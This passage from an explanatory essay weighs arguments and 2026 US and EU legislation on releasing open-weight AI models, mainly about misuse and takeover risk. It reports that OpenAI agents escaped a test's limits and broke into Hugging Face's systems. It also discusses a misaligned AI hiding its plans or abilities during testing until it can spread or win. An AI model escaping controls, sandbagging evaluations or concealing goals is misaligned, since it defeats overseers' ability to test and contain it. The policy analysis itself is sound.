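The letter's comparison with open-source software is its weakest part. Thousands of programmers can read the code of an open-source operating system, find a mistake and release a fix. The blogger thezvi objected in *AI #179 Part 2* that most of these advantages do not carry over to open weights. A researcher can study a model's behaviour and train a better version, but cannot read its billions of weights as if they were code, and a criminal has no reason to install the better version.

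The signatories also did not say how much harm would make a restriction timely. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be tolerable for hacking, where the first victims lose money or data, but it is a poor rule for an engineered pandemic.

### Testing every capable model

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei denied wanting to ban open models. He proposed instead that governments keep powerful chips out of China, deter companies from distilling closed models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

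Amodei was responding partly to reports that American officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open models. He thought a ban would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer, because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI in secret, a danger that would be the same whether or not that government published other models.

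Testing has the advantage of basing the decision to restrict a model on evidence about that model. An open model that can't help with a weapon would pass, and a dangerous closed model would still face scrutiny.

However, if a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, limit who can use the dangerous skills and take the test again. The developer of an open model can't rely on filters, so it must either remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private. A testing requirement may therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

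Scott Alexander noticed that Amodei had defended only open models "that don’t have dangerous capabilities", and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei's answer is that testing should determine whether developers can reduce the risk, perhaps by removing part of a model before publication. thezvi argued that no law can both let people publish any model they like and prevent catastrophes. That is probably right, and people who favour testing should say openly that some models would fail the tests and stay private.

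A testing rule also has to apply worldwide. If American developers had to withhold a model that failed, a Chinese company could still publish a similar one. Amodei admitted that China would have to take part, but he thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would suffer from them too. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI supports his view somewhat, since under it developers should suspend a release that crosses a red line. But unlike a treaty, the framework is voluntary, and it has only one large developer behind it.

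### Letting a small disaster come first

Alexander is neutral about open models and doubts they can last, but he opposes fighting them now. He argues that the public resents precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, citing the September 11 attacks and Covid-19. He thinks safety advocates have limited influence and should use it only where waiting for the first harm would be too late.

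By that test, criminal hacking doesn't need action in advance, but AI takeover does, because a clever AI would hide its plans until it was sure of winning. Alexander expects hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage, followed by lawsuits against some careless companies and then a ban on open models. He also thinks the closed developers' lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone.

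His best argument is that restricting open models early could deprive people of the chance to own an AI outright rather than use one on a company's terms, which might be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". If defenders cope better than he expects, society gets that freedom without a disaster. He would be shocked if that happened, but thinks little would be lost by finding out.

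Alexander himself raised the reply about biology, that the first AI-assisted attack might not be small. A 2026 incident also provides evidence about how governments respond to a warning. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Members of Congress quickly introduced bills, including one that would require companies to be able to shut their models down, but none had become law by the beginning of December. The incident is only weak evidence against Alexander, because it killed nobody and the agents did not come from an open model.

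Waiting could also produce worse laws. Kapoor and Narayanan fear rules that an executive imposes in an emergency without debate, and a government that panics after an attack is likely to write such rules. It might ban harmless open models along with dangerous ones. Supporters of openness might do better with a narrow law that legislators debate before an attack.

### Accepting some deaths to reduce a larger risk

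In the 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year. He still thought that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. He thinks open models reduce it slightly by letting people outside the big companies study how models work and retrain them, and by showing the public what AI can do. The reduction can be very small and still outweigh the deaths. Suppose, as an invented assumption, that the extra danger lasts five years before better defenses end it:

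misuse deaths = 100,000 × 5 = 500,000

share of the world's population = 500,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.006 percent

If a takeover killed everyone, lowering its probability from 30 percent to 29.994 percent would prevent as many deaths on average as the open models cause. Greenblatt thinks some people might survive, and he puts average deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, which raises the necessary reduction to about 0.009 percentage points. Even someone who thought the risk of takeover was only 0.1 percent would accept the trade if open models removed about a tenth of that risk.

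By the same arithmetic, publishing the weights would do more harm than all the bioterrorism in the example if it raised the chance of takeover by 0.01 percentage points. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether openness lowers or raises the risk of takeover, and nobody can measure an effect that small.

There are plausible reasons both to restrict open models and to allow them. Greenblatt accepts that open models help outsiders speed up AI development in general, which he thinks is probably bad. Commenters under his post added that open models could give states such as North Korea a strong starting point, and that a misaligned model might hide its abilities during testing and then spread out of control once published. Buterin would add that open models have a benefit Greenblatt didn't rely on, because strong rivals make it harder for one AI to dominate.

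The benefits to research may not require publishing the most capable models either. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest models, since most worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt expected them to move to larger models as their tools improved, but he also said that open release would benefit research much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. The strongest reply to him is that such access would provide much of the benefit without the deaths from misuse.

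Greenblatt was less enthusiastic about the trade than one might expect from the numbers. He called it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would not campaign for such releases, but he thought people worried about takeover should not campaign against them either. He considered it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority rather than leave the decision to an impartial body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

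He would also change his mind once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. That point may be close. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest draft of a major AI bill would already require companies to disclose when their AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

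### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

At the start of December 2026, no US federal law required developers to pass a safety test before publishing a model's weights. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or approval.

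Members of Congress have proposed several stricter measures:

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would mean for open models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from large developers, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency | Could stop a release, but not the use of copies that people already have |
| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release | Could delay publication by up to 60 days and make it depend on changes |
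| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems | Almost nothing, because it covers models that companies host |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar Chinese open models from government devices and from software that agencies buy | Private companies and individuals could still use them |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's emergency power applies to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This is the provision most relevant to open weights, but it would help only if officials recognised the danger before a model was published. The bill's strictest duties apply to developers with very large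 revenues and AI spending, so a smaller company could publish a dangerous model without meeting them.

The American AI Security Act is closer to Amodei's proposal. The agency would check models for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and a developer could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. This review would let officials object while the weights were still private.

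Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, while Trump remains president. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

The US government did not impose the general ban on Chinese open models that people feared in July. By mid-October, it had not put their developers on its trade blacklist either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Besides the FIREWALL Act, a draft defense bill would stop the Department of Defense from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them.

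A wider ban would disrupt many American companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by congressional Republicans on these companies' dependence on Chinese models. In August, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much to use. Uren found the report vague about the security risks but praised its recommendation to build an American alternative.

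Others want the government to promote openness and safety together. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that safer open models should be a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passed independent risk evaluations. Either plan might give honest users a safer choice, but a terrorist would still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

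Any American licensing system might also face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that lawmakers should still build in constitutional free speech protections.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them, but it mostly excuses developers who publish the weights under a free and open licence. The exception doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test how people could misuse them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

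The European rules, like Amodei's proposal, treat powerful open and closed models alike. But developers do their own testing, and the Act sets no test score above which a model must stay private. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a small model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

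### Where d/acc writers stand

Buterin's position is closest to Kapoor and Narayanan's, since he also relies mainly on protections that work whatever model an attacker has. He is more willing than they are to restrict developers, because he takes the danger of superintelligent AI more seriously. His emergency brake would stop nearly all advanced AI at once, which Kapoor and Narayanan would surely consider extraordinary.

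Buterin agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that no single country should race for a monopoly on superintelligence, and both would build controls into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would have chips work only for approved owners. Buterin would have either all industrial chips run or none, because he does not trust any government to choose the approved owners.

Buterin shares the fear, expressed throughout the July letter, that a few providers will dominate, but he does not want the frontier to move faster. He approves of Moonshot's decision to leave offensive hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1, and pre-release testing is compatible with that view, since a developer has to test a model to know whether it lacks those skills. Identity checks for approved users, which Anthropic and OpenAI rely on, are harder for him to accept.

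Writers sympathetic to d/acc disagree about how far to restrict dangerous open models. Nielsen's worry about undiscovered "recipes for ruin" leads towards something like the agreement on virologist models that Hendrycks and colleagues want. At the other extreme, the people Buterin criticised for adopting the d/acc label while caring mostly about decentralized AI would probably be content with the July letter. They would be inclined to publish an open model that knew a great deal about dangerous viruses. Buterin's recent statements suggest that he would want the developer to remove its knowledge of virology first.
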